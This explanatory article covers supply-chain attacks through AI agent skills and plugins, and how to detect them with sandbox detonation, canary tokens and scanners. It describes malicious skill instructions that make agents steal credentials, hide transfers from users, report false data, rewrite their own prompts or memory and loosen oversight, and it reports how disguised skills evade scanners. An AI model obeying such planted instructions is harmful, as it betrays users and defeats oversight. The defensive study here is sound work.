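# Testing new agent skills and plugins in a sandbox before use

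## Agent skills, plugins and the risk of installing them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and use online services. People extend agents with skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and data that an agent loads to gain an ability, such as filling in PDF forms. Strangers write many of these skills and publish them on open sites, and an installed skill has the agent's access to the user's files, keys and network connection. A malicious skill is therefore a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a component they chose to install. A user can screen for such attacks by running each new skill in an isolated environment before giving it access to real files, keys or networks.

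Anthropic introduced the skill format, and OpenAI, LangChain and the agent OpenClaw have since adopted it. The open Agent Skills *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, with a name, a description of up to 1,024 characters and a body of free text. Scripts, reference documents and templates are optional.

Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, explains the format with a small, harmless skill called `summarize-changes`. Its folder holds a single file, which begins with a description of what the skill does (summarize uncommitted changes) and when to use it (when someone asks what changed). The command `git diff HEAD` comes next and lists the edits a programmer has not yet committed to the project's history. A short paragraph then instructs the model to summarize the edits in two or three bullet points and list any risks.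 The user types "What did I change?" and gets an answer. A malicious skill needs only the same three parts: a description that helps decide when the skill is used, a command that runs on the user's machine, and prose that the model follows.

A plugin can bundle skills with other components. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* lists what one can include: skills (which supply knowledge and procedures), helper agents, hooks (actions that run on events such as the start of a session), background monitors and tool servers. A tool server is a program that connects the agent to outside services by offering it functions to call, such as a database query, usually over a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

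Users find skills and plugins on public sites called registries, such as ClawHub (the registry for OpenClaw) and skills.sh, which have grown fast. ClawHub had over 30,000 skills in March 2026 (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026, *MALSKILLS*). A later count found at least 67,453 there and over 963,000 on skills.sh (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *From Instructions to Exploits*). Registries collect and count skills so differently that the totals are hard to compare.

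### From publication to execution

An author publishes a skill by uploading its folder to a registry or pushing it to a public code repository. This requires only an account, and the skill has not yet run on anyone else's machine. Some registries screen uploads; ClawHub, for instance, uses the malware service VirusTotal and its own scanner. Zhao and colleagues observe that skills reverse the usual assumption in program analysis, which is that the developer is honest but may have made mistakes. A skill's developer may be the attacker, as in the ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub.

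Installing a skill mostly means copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. This requires the user's permission to write files, and copying a plain skill doesn't execute anything. In Claude Code, the folder's location determines where the skill is available. A skill in the user's home directory loads in every project on that machine, one committed to a repository is available to everyone who works in that repository, and one inside a plugin loads wherever the plugin is enabled.

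An agent loads skills in stages to save space in the model's context (the text the model is working from). At startup it loads only each skill's name and description, which take roughly 100 tokens per skill. When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the whole SKILL.md, and it opens the bundled scripts and documents only when it needs them. The model therefore reads the author's description before anyone has used the skill, and that description helps determine when the rest loads. Most of the content may stay unread until a particular task requires it.

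Privileges matter most during the execution stage. Wang, He and colleagues stress that an installed skill runs through the agent's own software rather than as an isolated program. That software interprets the skill, runs its scripts and passes its requests to the tools for files, commands and network access. The operating system treats all this as the user's own activity. An attacker with no rights on the machine can therefore write "read this file and upload it" into a skill, and an agent that obeys will act with the user's rights. Plugins also run arbitrary code with the user's privileges, as *plugins the marketplace* (2026), a training brief on a personal site, warns.

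Agents commonly ask for permission before a risky action, which gives the user a last chance to intervene. A skill can bypass this prompt through `allowed-tools`, an optional field in SKILL.md that lists tools the skill may use without asking. The specification marks the field as experimental, and support varies between agents. If an agent supports it, the skill's author decides which tools need no approval.

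### Commands that run before the model reads anything

Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) tested whether a well-trained model would recognise a malicious skill and refuse it. Datadog had found a skill called Clawsights, which offered Claude Code users a place on a leaderboard. The skill instructed the agent to fetch the user's access token for GitHub, the code-hosting service, and send it to the leaderboard's server with a usage report. The researchers redirected the upload to a domain they controlled and ran the skill in Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6. The model described the credential theft and refused to continue.

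They then moved the command that steals the token into the kind of line that `summarize-changes` uses for its list of edits. When someone invokes the skill, Claude Code immediately runs the command in that line and replaces the line with the output before the model receives the text. Anthropic calls this dynamic context injection. In the second test, the model again declined to execute the skill, but the command had already stolen the token. Training the model can't prevent this, because the model takes no part in running the command.

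The first refusal was not dependable either. When Datadog repeated the test with the later model Opus 4.7, Claude Code consistently ran the skill without identifying the theft. Datadog presents this as an observation about its own runs, which is fair given that it covers one skill and two models. Still, it shows that a single refusal does not guarantee that the same agent will refuse the same skill when running a different model.

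Plugins have further ways to run code without waiting for the model to choose it. For Claude Code, Anthropic documents these:

| Component | What sets it off | What then runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded command in a skill | Someone invokes the skill | A shell command, whose output goes into the text for the model |
| Hook | An event, such as the start of a session or a submitted prompt | A shell command, or a request that sends the event's data to a web address |
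| Tool server | The user enables the plugin | A program that stays available to the agent |
| Monitor | An interactive session with the plugin active | A shell command that lasts the whole session, outside any sandbox |

Each of these has ordinary uses, such as a hook that formats code after every edit or a monitor that watches a log for errors. But enabling a plugin, even just to look at it, may start a stranger's program. Organisations can use a managed setting, `disableSkillShellExecution`, to turn off embedded commands in skills from users, projects, plugins and added directories. Datadog recommends using this setting along with code review for any change to a project's skills folder.

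### Where the human check drops out

In the familiar case, a person picks a skill from a registry and can read its files before deciding to install it. How much this protects them depends on whether they read the files and whether the files change after installation.

A weaker version of this case involves no installation. Claude Code loads skills from a copied code repository once the user has accepted a general prompt to trust the workspace, and that one answer covers every skill in the project. A skill in a subdirectory loads only when the agent first reads or edits a file there, so a user who checks the menu of available skills at the start of a session will not see it. A project skill can also have the same name as one that ships with Claude Code, such as `code-review`, and the command then runs the project's version.

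An agent with a command line and a network connection can also find a skill and install it by itself, by downloading a folder into its skills directory. Suppose a user asks for a slide deck and the agent looks for a presentation skill. The user may never learn that the agent installed one. The only human check left is the permission prompt for the download, and that disappears too if the user has pre-approved such commands or left the agent to work unattended. The model then chooses between skills based on descriptions that the skills' authors wrote.

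In the remaining case, the agent writes the skill. Claude Code's `/run-skill-generator` command gets a project's program running and saves a skill containing the install commands, settings and launch script that worked. Another command, `/verify`, builds and runs the program to confirm that a change works, and writes a recipe if none is recorded. Later sessions and other agents follow the recipe. A version recorded at the top of a repository replaces the built-in `/verify`, and recent versions of Claude Code also direct the model to run that skill before most commits.

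A stranger's instructions can get into a skill here even though no stranger publishes it, because the agent works out how to launch a program partly from project files, such as the README, that a stranger may have written. If the agent follows a harmful build step once, that step could end up in a skill that many later sessions follow. A person starts both commands and can review the new file before committing it, but nothing in the process requires that review. For screening, it therefore makes sense to treat a skill as new whenever a new folder or new text appears, whoever or whatever put it there.

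### How a skill differs from an npm or PyPI package

Programmers have faced a similar risk for years. npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python, are open registries where strangers, including attackers, publish code that others install by name. Malicious packages read credentials, download further code, run commands and send data out. Much of this experience applies to agent skills, and Zhao and colleagues built their list of behaviours to look for in skills from studies of such packages.

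Malicious packages and malicious skills tend to act at different times. A package can carry a script that runs during installation, and more of its code runs when a program imports it. An analyst who installs and imports a package on an isolated machine will therefore often see the attack, though some packages wait for a particular function call. A plain skill usually does nothing on installation. The agent uses it when a user's request matches its description, and even then the attack may be on only one branch of the instructions. A tester therefore has to give the agent a task to see what the skill does.

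Unlike a package, which is code, a skill may do harm through a sentence in its instructions. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for making PowerPoint presentations whose editing instructions require the agent to run a bundled backup script on the finished file. The script uploads the file to a third party's server. On its own, the instruction looks like sensible practice. The script is a short upload program of a kind that legitimate skills also contain, so a rule against all outgoing transfers would flag those skills too. Together, the instruction and the script steal the file, and the agent carries out the theft as part of the work the user requested.

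Wang, He and colleagues give an example spread across three files. The prose instructions are to create a diagnostic bundle to help with a connection problem, a configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle and specifies an upload address, and a script uploads the bundle. A skill could work without the script, since an agent with a command line can copy and send the data by following written instructions.

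This makes the model part of the program, so the same skill may do different things under two models, as Datadog's results with Clawsights show, or under two wordings of a request. A package, by contrast, mostly does the same thing each time it runs on the same machine with the same inputs.

The two kinds of risk can also occur together. An example configuration in Anthropic's plugin documentation starts a tool server with `npx`, a command that can fetch a package from npm and run it. The plugin's folder then contains the package's name but not its code, so a reviewer could read every file in the folder without seeing the server code that will run.

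### Sandboxes, detonation and canary tokens

If users cannot tell what a skill will do by reading it, they can run it in a sandbox, which is an isolated, monitored environment that holds nothing of value. Deliberately running untrusted software there to see what it does is called detonation.

Malware analysts used sandbox testing long before agents existed. *Automated Web Patrol with Strider HoneyMonkeys* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) describes an influential automated version from Microsoft Research, built to find websites that attack their visitors. A program opened a web browser inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that can be deleted and restored), visited an address, clicked on nothing and waited about two minutes. Monitoring software recorded every file and system setting that changed. If an attack showed up, the system destroyed the virtual machine and started a clean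 one. In the first month it found 752 attacking addresses on 288 sites. Repeating the visits with nearly up-to-date machines also exposed an attack on a flaw that had no patch yet.

HoneyMonkey could detect attacks without a list of known ones. Nobody had clicked to approve an installation, so a new executable file outside the browser's own folders could only have come from a break-in. The researchers also found that a test can miss an attack if it ends too soon or runs on an overloaded machine, a limit that every later sandbox shares.

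The practice is now standard enough to appear in the US government's catalogue of security measures, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Control SC-44, "Detonation Chambers", covers opening email attachments, running suspicious applications and following web links in an isolated environment. NIST distinguishes these chambers, which are meant to identify malicious code quickly before it reaches users, from long-running decoy systems that defenders use to study intruders.

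The control predates agent skills. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-44* matches it to 22 entries in a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Most of them concern phishing, Office documents, or a link or file that a person opens, and none describes an agent obeying written instructions. Security researchers have applied detonation to open-source packages, installing and importing them in a sandbox while recording files, commands and connections. Detonation is still uncommon for skills. Of six existing scanning tools that Wang, He and colleagues compared, only one ran the skill.

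HoneyMonkey's simple test does not work for skills either. A web page should not install programs, but a useful skill may need to read files, run commands and contact servers, so a log of these events is little evidence of malice. A canary token allows a test closer to HoneyMonkey's. It is a fake secret with no legitimate use, such as an invented cloud password in a file where a real one would normally be. Neither `summarize-changes` nor a skill for editing slides needs to open that file. If the fake password appears in outgoing traffic, the tester knows that sending it was not part of the skill's job.

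## What malicious skills have been found to do

Most of the malicious skills researchers have collected try to get a password-stealing program onto the user's machine. Others take files or keys directly, and a few change how the agent behaves. A sandbox test needs to check for all of these, but they leave evidence in different places, and some leave almost none.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

In February 2026, Koi Security reported an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the ClawHub registry. Its researcher Oren Yomtov, with help from his OpenClaw agent, found 341 malicious skills, according to SC Media. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 335 of these used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. Koi called the campaign ClawHavoc.

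A prerequisite is something the user must install before a skill will work. Many legitimate skills have one. For example, a skill for converting video may need a separate conversion program. The ClawHavoc skills looked just as ordinary, with names like `solana-wallet-tracker` and `youtube-summarize-pro`. The malware doesn't have to be in the skill's folder, because the user or the agent downloads it from elsewhere while following the setup steps.

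*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces text from a malicious skill posing as a Google Workspace tool. Its "Prerequisites" section lists a program called `openclaw-agent` as required, and gives a download address and an instruction to run the file. The paper compares this text to a phishing email about an urgent system update. Both use the same trick, but the skill targets an agent, which treats the text as normal guidance and complies.

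Once the program is running, the rest of the attack no longer depends on the skill. An October 2026 VirusTotal post about its new Mac sandbox describes what one data-stealing program did. It showed a fake system window asking for the device password, checked that the password worked, and used it to install a program that runs at startup. It then opened the Mac's password store, Safari's cookies, the Notes database and the user's command history, packed copies into an archive and uploaded them. Finally, it downloaded a second program and deleted the folder it had used. Only 6 of 76 antivirus engines recognised the file, but almost every step involved opening a file, starting a program or making a connection, all of which a monitored sandbox can record. A Linux sandbox could not run this Mac program, but it would still record the attempt to download it.

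Other teams found similar skills at about the same time. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills, including 314 from a single ClawHub account. Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills were distributing Atomic Stealer, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

### A narrow set of attacks

Guo and colleagues collected a larger set of 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts. They searched the registry and its mirrors for skills named in published incident reports and for others by the same accounts, and recovered deleted ones from the history of public code repositories. Two researchers then read every skill to confirm that it was malicious.

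The collection was very uniform. Of the skills, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite to get in, and 609 (86.6%) delivered malware. Two accounts had published 569 of the skills (81%). About a third, 247, targeted cryptocurrency wallets or the secret phrases that unlock them, and most of those came from one account.

Among the rest, 33 skills stole credentials, 18 stole other data, 15 tried to gain higher privileges on the machine and 7 fetched and ran remote code. Some of the malicious code is reused. A skill called `math-calculator` contains a script that opens a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the user's machine. The script does the same thing as code in a malicious PyPI package, except that the attacker's address is different.

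Guo and colleagues conclude that most malicious skills are conventional malware delivered in a new way. Each step looks like part of the agent's task. Reading credentials looks like setting up a login, collecting files looks like gathering context, and running a command looks like starting a helper program.

An earlier study by Liu and colleagues ran suspected skills from two platforms in containers and confirmed 157 as malicious. The set was just as lopsided, since Guo and colleagues report that 86 of the 157 came from a single upload of near-identical skills imitating brands such as Spotify, DocuSign and LinkedIn. Most of the others ran remote code or stole credentials, and attacks made only of written instructions were rare. Running a suspected skill gives better evidence than reading it, but is more likely to catch attacks that do something observable, so the study may have missed some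 of the written ones.

Both collections contain only attacks that somebody noticed, so they are a poor guide to what a more careful attacker would do. A test must still catch at least the kinds of attack they contain, and fake prerequisites are clearly the first priority.

### Skills that change the agent

According to Guo and colleagues, 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) instead targeted the agent's "control plane", meaning its goals, its identity, how it ranks instructions, and what happens when a session starts or ends. Malicious npm and PyPI packages have no equivalent.

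One example, `project-init`, persists through a hook that its setup script writes into Claude Code's settings file. Every new session then fetches and runs code from the attacker, even if the user never invokes the skill again.

Two other skills, `moltbookagent` and `publish-dist`, carry the description "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent". A helper script replaces the statement of purpose in the agent's prompt so that the agent serves a named outside party. The new text also instructs the agent to collect other agents' prompts and spread the project to them. A fourth skill, `autonomous-mobile-builder`, puts a mandatory policy above its ordinary instructions. The policy restricts the agent to a fixed reply, forbids it to explain its actions and routes them through the tool that runs commands.

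VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) lists five techniques seen in OpenClaw skills: remote execution, self-spreading, persistence, data theft and changes to the agent's memory files. OpenClaw agents keep notes in these files and reread them in later sessions, so a sentence saved there can go on influencing the agent after the user has deleted the skill.

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes two malicious skills. One, `agent-hardening`, claims to be a read-only check of an agent's memory for hidden text, but it contains an instruction to save a rule in that memory that makes the agent end every response with a line crediting the attacker. The other has the agent register on a site called ClawNotes and immediately save a reminder that it has unread replies there. VirusTotal gives no total for skills like these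 because its simple rules could not distinguish them from legitimate skills that also mention memory files.

### Malicious skills without malicious code

The same post summarises VirusTotal's analysis of 35,878 skills, of which it classed 6,637 as malicious. In 62% of those, the attack was written in plain sentences in the skill's documentation for the agent to follow, and the skill contained no malicious code.

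Some of these sentences lead to ordinary theft. Four skills named `api-helper`, which offer help with connecting to online services, contain an instruction to send all available keys and tokens to an outside address. They describe this as a standard security practice and instruct the agent not to mention the address to the user. A skill for writing sales emails has the agent blind-copy every message, along with a research spreadsheet, to an outside mailbox. The data leaves through the email account that the user connected to send email, so the traffic goes to a server the tester would expect to see.

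The hardest example for a sandbox to catch is a skill that looks up health statistics from the World Health Organization. One line instructs the agent to report the malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero, whatever the real figure is. An agent that follows this instruction still reads the correct data from the WHO server and sends no data elsewhere, but it gives the user a false answer.

All three examples come from a group of 90 skills (1.4% of the malicious ones) whose authors also hid the instruction from human readers, so they may not be typical of the rest.

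VirusTotal's 62% seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, who found almost no attacks by written instruction among their 703 skills. Part of the difference may come from how each team classifies fake prerequisites. A SKILL.md that only gives instructions to download and run a program contains no malicious code, so it could fall within VirusTotal's 62%. Guo and colleagues use such a skill to illustrate an attack by instruction, but they count most of the fake prerequisites in their collection as attacks through code. The samples also differ in date and origin, and the published figures don't show how much each factor contributes.

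### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary even more. The security company Snyk published one of the early counts in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports much larger counts from the antivirus company ESET. Each share below is calculated from the two numbers beside it.

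| Who counted | When (2026) | Skills covered | Counted as malicious | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi Security | February | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Snyk | Early in the year | 3,984 | 76 | 2% |
| Liu and colleagues | Early in the year | Over 98,000 | 157 | 0.2% |
| ESET | March | 60,000 | About 600 | 1% |
| ESET | May | Almost 900,000 | Over 3,000 | 0.3% |
| VirusTotal | October | 35,878 | 6,637 | 18% |

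Some of the difference comes from when each count was made. Koi counted while one large campaign was filling a small registry. Bitdefender looked at OpenClaw skills from the platform's first few weeks and found an even higher malicious share, about 17%, according to Unit 42. Registries often delete malicious skills soon after someone reports them, so a later count of the same site can miss them. A count of malicious skills can also be misleading without the total scanned. ESET's count rose fivefold in the two months between its two rows, but the number of skills it scanned rose fifteenfold, so the malicious share fell.

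How a study collects skills can also affect its results. Koi covered a whole registry, while VirusTotal covered skills submitted to it, and people may be more likely to submit files they already distrust. VirusTotal's labels come from an automated pipeline, and the malicious set includes a few demonstrations with harmless payloads.

Some collections start from a list of known attackers. Guo and colleagues, for example, searched for more skills by accounts named in earlier reports. Their manual review kept harmless skills out, but the search was still more likely to find attackers who had already been caught, so the 81% from two accounts partly reflects where the team looked. A study that labelled everything from a listed account as malicious without reading it would also count any harmless skills from that account.

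The widest gap comes from counting flawed skills as malicious. Snyk found security flaws in 1,467 of the 3,984 skills it examined, or 37%. About 13% had at least one flaw that it rated critical, but it confirmed malicious payloads in only 76 skills, about 2%. A skill whose author carelessly left a password in a script is flawed and may well be dangerous to install, but it isn't an attack. A headline that calls all 37% malicious overstates Snyk's confirmed count by a factor of about 19.

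ESET's "suspicious" category has a similar problem. It held over 25,000 skills in May, about eight times as many as the malicious category. ESET looked for capabilities such as running commands, reading files and loading credentials, but Help Net Security points out that these can all support legitimate tasks.

*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, explicitly does not estimate how many skills are malicious. That seems right while researchers still disagree about what to count. Its dataset, from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, pairs 67,453 ClawHub skills with the registry's verdict and the results of three kinds of scanner. None of the percentages in the table is the probability that a particular skill is malicious, which depends heavily on the registry, the month and the author.

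### How a malicious skill gets chosen

Publishing a malicious skill is easy. At the time of its study, Snyk found that publishing on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) says that users often trust the marketplace and install skills without checking them.

Attackers borrow names that people already trust. Snyk observed typosquatting, an old trick from package registries in which the attacker picks a name that a hurried user could mistake for a well-known one. The imitation Spotify and DocuSign skills in Liu and colleagues' collection relied on famous brands. In the skills with fake prerequisites, the required program is called `openclaw-agent`, which sounds like part of OpenClaw. The attackers in a campaign on skills.sh cloned existing skills under lookalike names, according to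 TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

Popularity is not much of a safeguard either. The security firm AIR says a harmless fake skill it built reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

When an agent chooses which skill to use, the description the author wrote matters more than the skill's name. An attacker can write a description broad enough to match many requests, or one that makes the skill sound like a better fit than a competing legitimate skill.

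It is unclear how often attackers write a skill's name or description so that it loads for unrelated requests. Guo and colleagues recognise the header of SKILL.md, which holds both fields, as a separate point of attack, but they classify only the instructions and the code, so their figures don't cover it. Testers can also easily miss the problem, because starting a skill by name skips the selection step. They need a run in which the agent is free to choose a skill to discover, for example, that one for editing slides also loads when someone asks about invoices.

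### What each behaviour leaves behind

Real malicious skills cover few kinds of attack, so Guo and colleagues made their own examples of the rest. They classify each skill by where the attack is (in code, in written instructions, or split between them), what it does, and how the attacker worked it into the skill. Of the 15 behaviours they list, nine act on the machine, such as data theft or ransomware, and can use code, instructions or both. The other six act on the agent's reasoning and need written instructions. There are four ways to place code, three to place instructions and three to split an attack, which gives 108 combinations (9 × 4 + 15 × 3 + 9 × 3).

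A language model wrote candidate skills for all 108. The researchers loaded each one into a coding agent in a container, gave the agent a task that matched the skill's advertised purpose, and recorded files, processes and network connections for up to six minutes. They kept only the 3,214 of 3,757 candidates that showed the expected behaviour. The pass rate was 94.5% for attacks in code, 91.9% for split attacks and 75.8% for written instructions.

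Attacks in code were easy to confirm. The median skill left seven separate pieces of matching evidence, such as a connection to the expected address, and the median split attack left six. For attacks in written instructions, the researchers relied on the agent's answer, searching it for telltale phrases and having a second language model judge it. They also accepted a skill if the agent noticed the attack and refused, so 75.8% is higher than the share of written attacks that worked.

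Guo and colleagues say that attacks by written instruction leave no trace in the record of system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system). This is true of an instruction to slant an answer, but not of an instruction to upload a file, because an agent that obeys has to make system calls to open the file and make a connection. What an attack does matters more to a tester than whether it is written as code or prose. The table combines the 15 behaviours from Guo and colleagues with the cases above.

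| Behaviour | Example | Trace in a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data theft | Sales emails blind-copied to an outsider | Files read, then data sent, possibly through a service the user has connected |
| Credential theft | `api-helper` sending out keys and tokens | A credential file read, then data sent; a key held in an environment variable may show up only in the outgoing data |
| Malware delivery or remote code execution | ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites | A program fetched and run |
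| Reverse shell | The script in `math-calculator` | A command shell with a connection to an outside address |
| Persistence | The session hook written by `project-init` | A persistent change to a settings file, startup entry or scheduled job |
| Privilege escalation | A command that gives a program administrator rights | A command run, and often a persistent change to permissions |
| Ransomware | Encrypting the user's documents | Many files read and rewritten |
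| Resource abuse | Mining cryptocurrency | A process that keeps the processor busy, often with network traffic |
| Rewritten identity or memory | `moltbookagent`, `agent-hardening` | A persistent change to the agent's prompt or memory files |
| Overridden rules, adopted role or leaked prompt | `autonomous-mobile-builder` | No trace on the machine unless the agent goes on to act; otherwise only the wording of its replies |
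| Redirected goals or false content | Malaria incidence reported as zero | No trace at all; only someone who knows the right answer can spot it |

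## Scanning a skill's files before running it

A scanner checks a skill's files without running the skill, usually in seconds. If the skill contains malware that someone has already identified, the scan may be all the testing it needs. But many harmless skills contain the same commands as malicious ones, and an attacker who expects a scan can disguise a skill to pass it. A tester therefore still has to run any skill that passes the scan.

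### Three ways to read one line

Many skills have a setup line like `curl <address> | bash`, which downloads a script and runs it immediately. Software companies often publish such a line as the normal way to install their products. Attackers use it too, and Unit 42 found it in early ClawHub skills that fetched Atomic Stealer.

The simplest scanners use pattern rules to search a skill's files for suspicious text. The rules are written as regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) or in YARA, a rule language common among malware analysts. If a legitimate installer and a malicious one contain the same suspicious line, a rule for that line flags both, because it doesn't consider what the skill is for.

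Code-flow analysis follows data through a program. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) looks for a chain in which a script reads sensitive data, encodes it and sends it out. Harmless code rarely contains the whole chain, so finding one is better evidence of malicious code than finding a suspicious word. For the installer line, though, the analysis can only show that text from the internet reaches a command shell, which is how every installer of this type works. It can't go further because the downloaded script isn't in the skill's folder.

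A language model can also read a skill's instructions and code together and assess whether they fit the skill's stated purpose. VirusTotal's Code Insight feature does this with Gemini 3 Flash, which reads SKILL.md and then the scripts and documents it refers to. If a skill downloads a file, the model may detect whether the file comes from the company whose service the skill uses or from an unrelated address, but it can't inspect what the server will send.

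A model's judgement can also be inconsistent. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless skill, `research-lookup`, whose setup instructions include a vendor's installer line. The paper's own detection system, which uses language models to weigh the evidence, labelled that line a benign setup instruction in one finding and remote code execution in another. It also labelled the skill's use of the API key it needs to log in to its service as data theft. The system finally classified the skill as malware, with a risk score of 92.

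*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine scanners. Five use only rules or code analysis, one relies on a language model, and three combine a language model with rules or code analysis.

Combining pattern matching with model review can cut costs and false alarms. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) first searches each file for 530 patterns. It passes files with no matches as safe and sends the passages around any matches to a model, which makes the decision. In a test on 1,650 files, 67% never reached the model, and the average check took about 0.8 seconds. SkillGate wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless files, compared with 17.4% and 50.4% for two other tools. However, it missed 23% of the malicious files, and by design it passes any harmful sentence that matches none of its patterns. The test assumed an attacker who did not know about SkillGate.

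### Four scanners on the same skills

Truong-Le and colleagues compared existing scanners on skills from public collections. They used 560 skills to choose settings, such as how many alerts were needed to label a skill malicious, and tested the scanners on another 140, of which 80 were malicious and 60 harmless.

| Scanner | How it works | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
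| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft OSS-Detect-Backdoor | Pattern rules written for software packages | 26 | 17 |
| YARA | Public collections of pattern rules | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Pattern rules and code-flow analysis | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | The same, plus the small model Qwen3:8B | 68 | 40 |

The scanners that caught a high share of the malicious skills also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Counting alerts didn't help separate the two groups. YARA produced an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one.

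False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real registry. More than half of the test skills were malicious, but in most counts of real registries the share was 2% or lower. If 1 skill in 100 were malicious, a scanner with the error rates of Cisco's default version would flag about 91 malicious skills and 5,445 harmless ones in every 10,000, so only about one flag in 60 would be correct. The actual false-positive rate may be slightly lower than the test suggests, because two-thirds of the harmless skills in the full collection came from a curated list that the researchers had not checked for malware themselves.

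Adding a language model, Qwen3:8B, made Cisco's scanner worse on both measures, but Qwen3:8B is small enough to run locally, so this result may not apply to larger models. Truong-Le and colleagues' own system uses a much larger model for its main decisions. Working from the skills' content alone, it caught 54 malicious skills and flagged 21 harmless ones. When the researchers also gave it the findings from pattern rules, it flagged only 3 harmless skills but caught just 28 malicious ones. Evidence from running the skills improved both figures.

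A scanner's accuracy also depends on the question its model is asked. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested whether scanners notice instructions that loosen human oversight of an agent. Cisco's scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector together found 51% of these instructions, and only 28% of their flags were correct. In most configurations, around a quarter of the flags were on instructions that tighten oversight. The model behind the scanners' analysis did better than the scanners when it was asked specifically about oversight rather than whether the skill was malicious. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best scanner.

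Scanners can perform very well in their developers' own tests. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that its scanner, SkillFortify, caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. The paper attributes the lack of false alarms partly to the harmless examples, which the researchers generated to contain nothing malicious. Code-flow analysis caught nothing in that test that pattern rules had missed.

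### What the files cannot show

SkillsMetric shows in more detail where scanning fails. Chen and colleagues made 266 malicious skills covering 16 types of attack, mostly by inserting payloads into real skills. They scored each skill in five ways: suspicious text, unusual statistical patterns that may indicate encoded data, the flow of sensitive data, odd combinations of software libraries, and differences between what the skill declares and what its code does.

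The scanner caught 93% of the skills that stole data, but only 8 of the 29 that fetched a remote script, the type closest to the installer line. It caught 5 of the 12 prompt injections, in which the skill's prose manipulates the agent, and all five also contained blocks of code. It caught none of the 11 skills that destroyed files or damaged permissions on the user's machine. A command that deletes a project folder looks the same as one that clears temporary files, and the scanner has no information about which folder the user wants to keep. Chen and colleagues caution that several of these groups are small and that a determined attacker could hide a payload better than they did.

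A scan of the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills flagged 1.75%. On manual inspection, most of the highest-scoring ones were legitimate security tools, such as programs for testing a company's defences. These tools contain the same dangerous-looking code as malware because they do similar things, but with permission.

Human reviewers can't always settle such cases. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a manual review of 359 flagged skills from public marketplaces. The reviewers confirmed 131 as malicious, classed 80 as security tools that could be used for legitimate or malicious purposes, and found 27 to be false alarms. They could not resolve the other 121.

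### Why scanners disagree

Scanners often disagree about which skills to flag. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the 67,453 ClawHub skills in their dataset. VirusTotal flagged 8%, a set of pattern rules flagged 7% and SkillSpector flagged 49%. Of the skills with at least one flag, 82% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 were flagged by all three. *Context Matters* (2026) also found low agreement when it compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh.

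The tools disagree largely because they look for different things. VirusTotal collects the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines on the bundled files, while SkillSpector uses a language model to assess the instructions and the powers a skill asks for. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally classed as malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. But of the 25,504 that ClawHub classed as suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. These figures don't measure accuracy, since ClawHub's verdicts are also automated.

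SkillSpector often flags skills that have a lot of power but don't misuse it. For example, the `granola` skill uses the login token from a user's desktop app to copy their meeting notes to local files. It does this openly, and ClawHub classed it as clean, but SkillSpector gave it a score of 100.

One scanner can also miss what another finds in the same file. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) includes sample results for `csv-summarizer`, a demonstration skill from the security firm Trail of Bits. The skill's stated purpose is to summarise a data file, but it also prints all environment variables, where programs often keep keys. Cisco's scanner reported no findings and rated the skill safe, while SkillSpector recommended caution and reported a high-severity finding in the script.

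### Disguised skills

None of these tests involved an attacker trying to get past a particular scanner. Ji and colleagues changed how malicious skills looked without changing what they did, then scanned them again. Cisco's scanner detected 98.6% of 622 real malicious skills from Guo and colleagues' collection before the changes, and about 10% afterward.

They also tested two ways of disguising malicious skills against eight scanners, using 1,613 such skills from a ClawHub archive. The more effective method got past each scanner more than 90% of the time. The other got past a scanner that combines rules with a language model 96% of the time. The disguised skills remained about as useful in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so a victim would have little reason to suspect anything.

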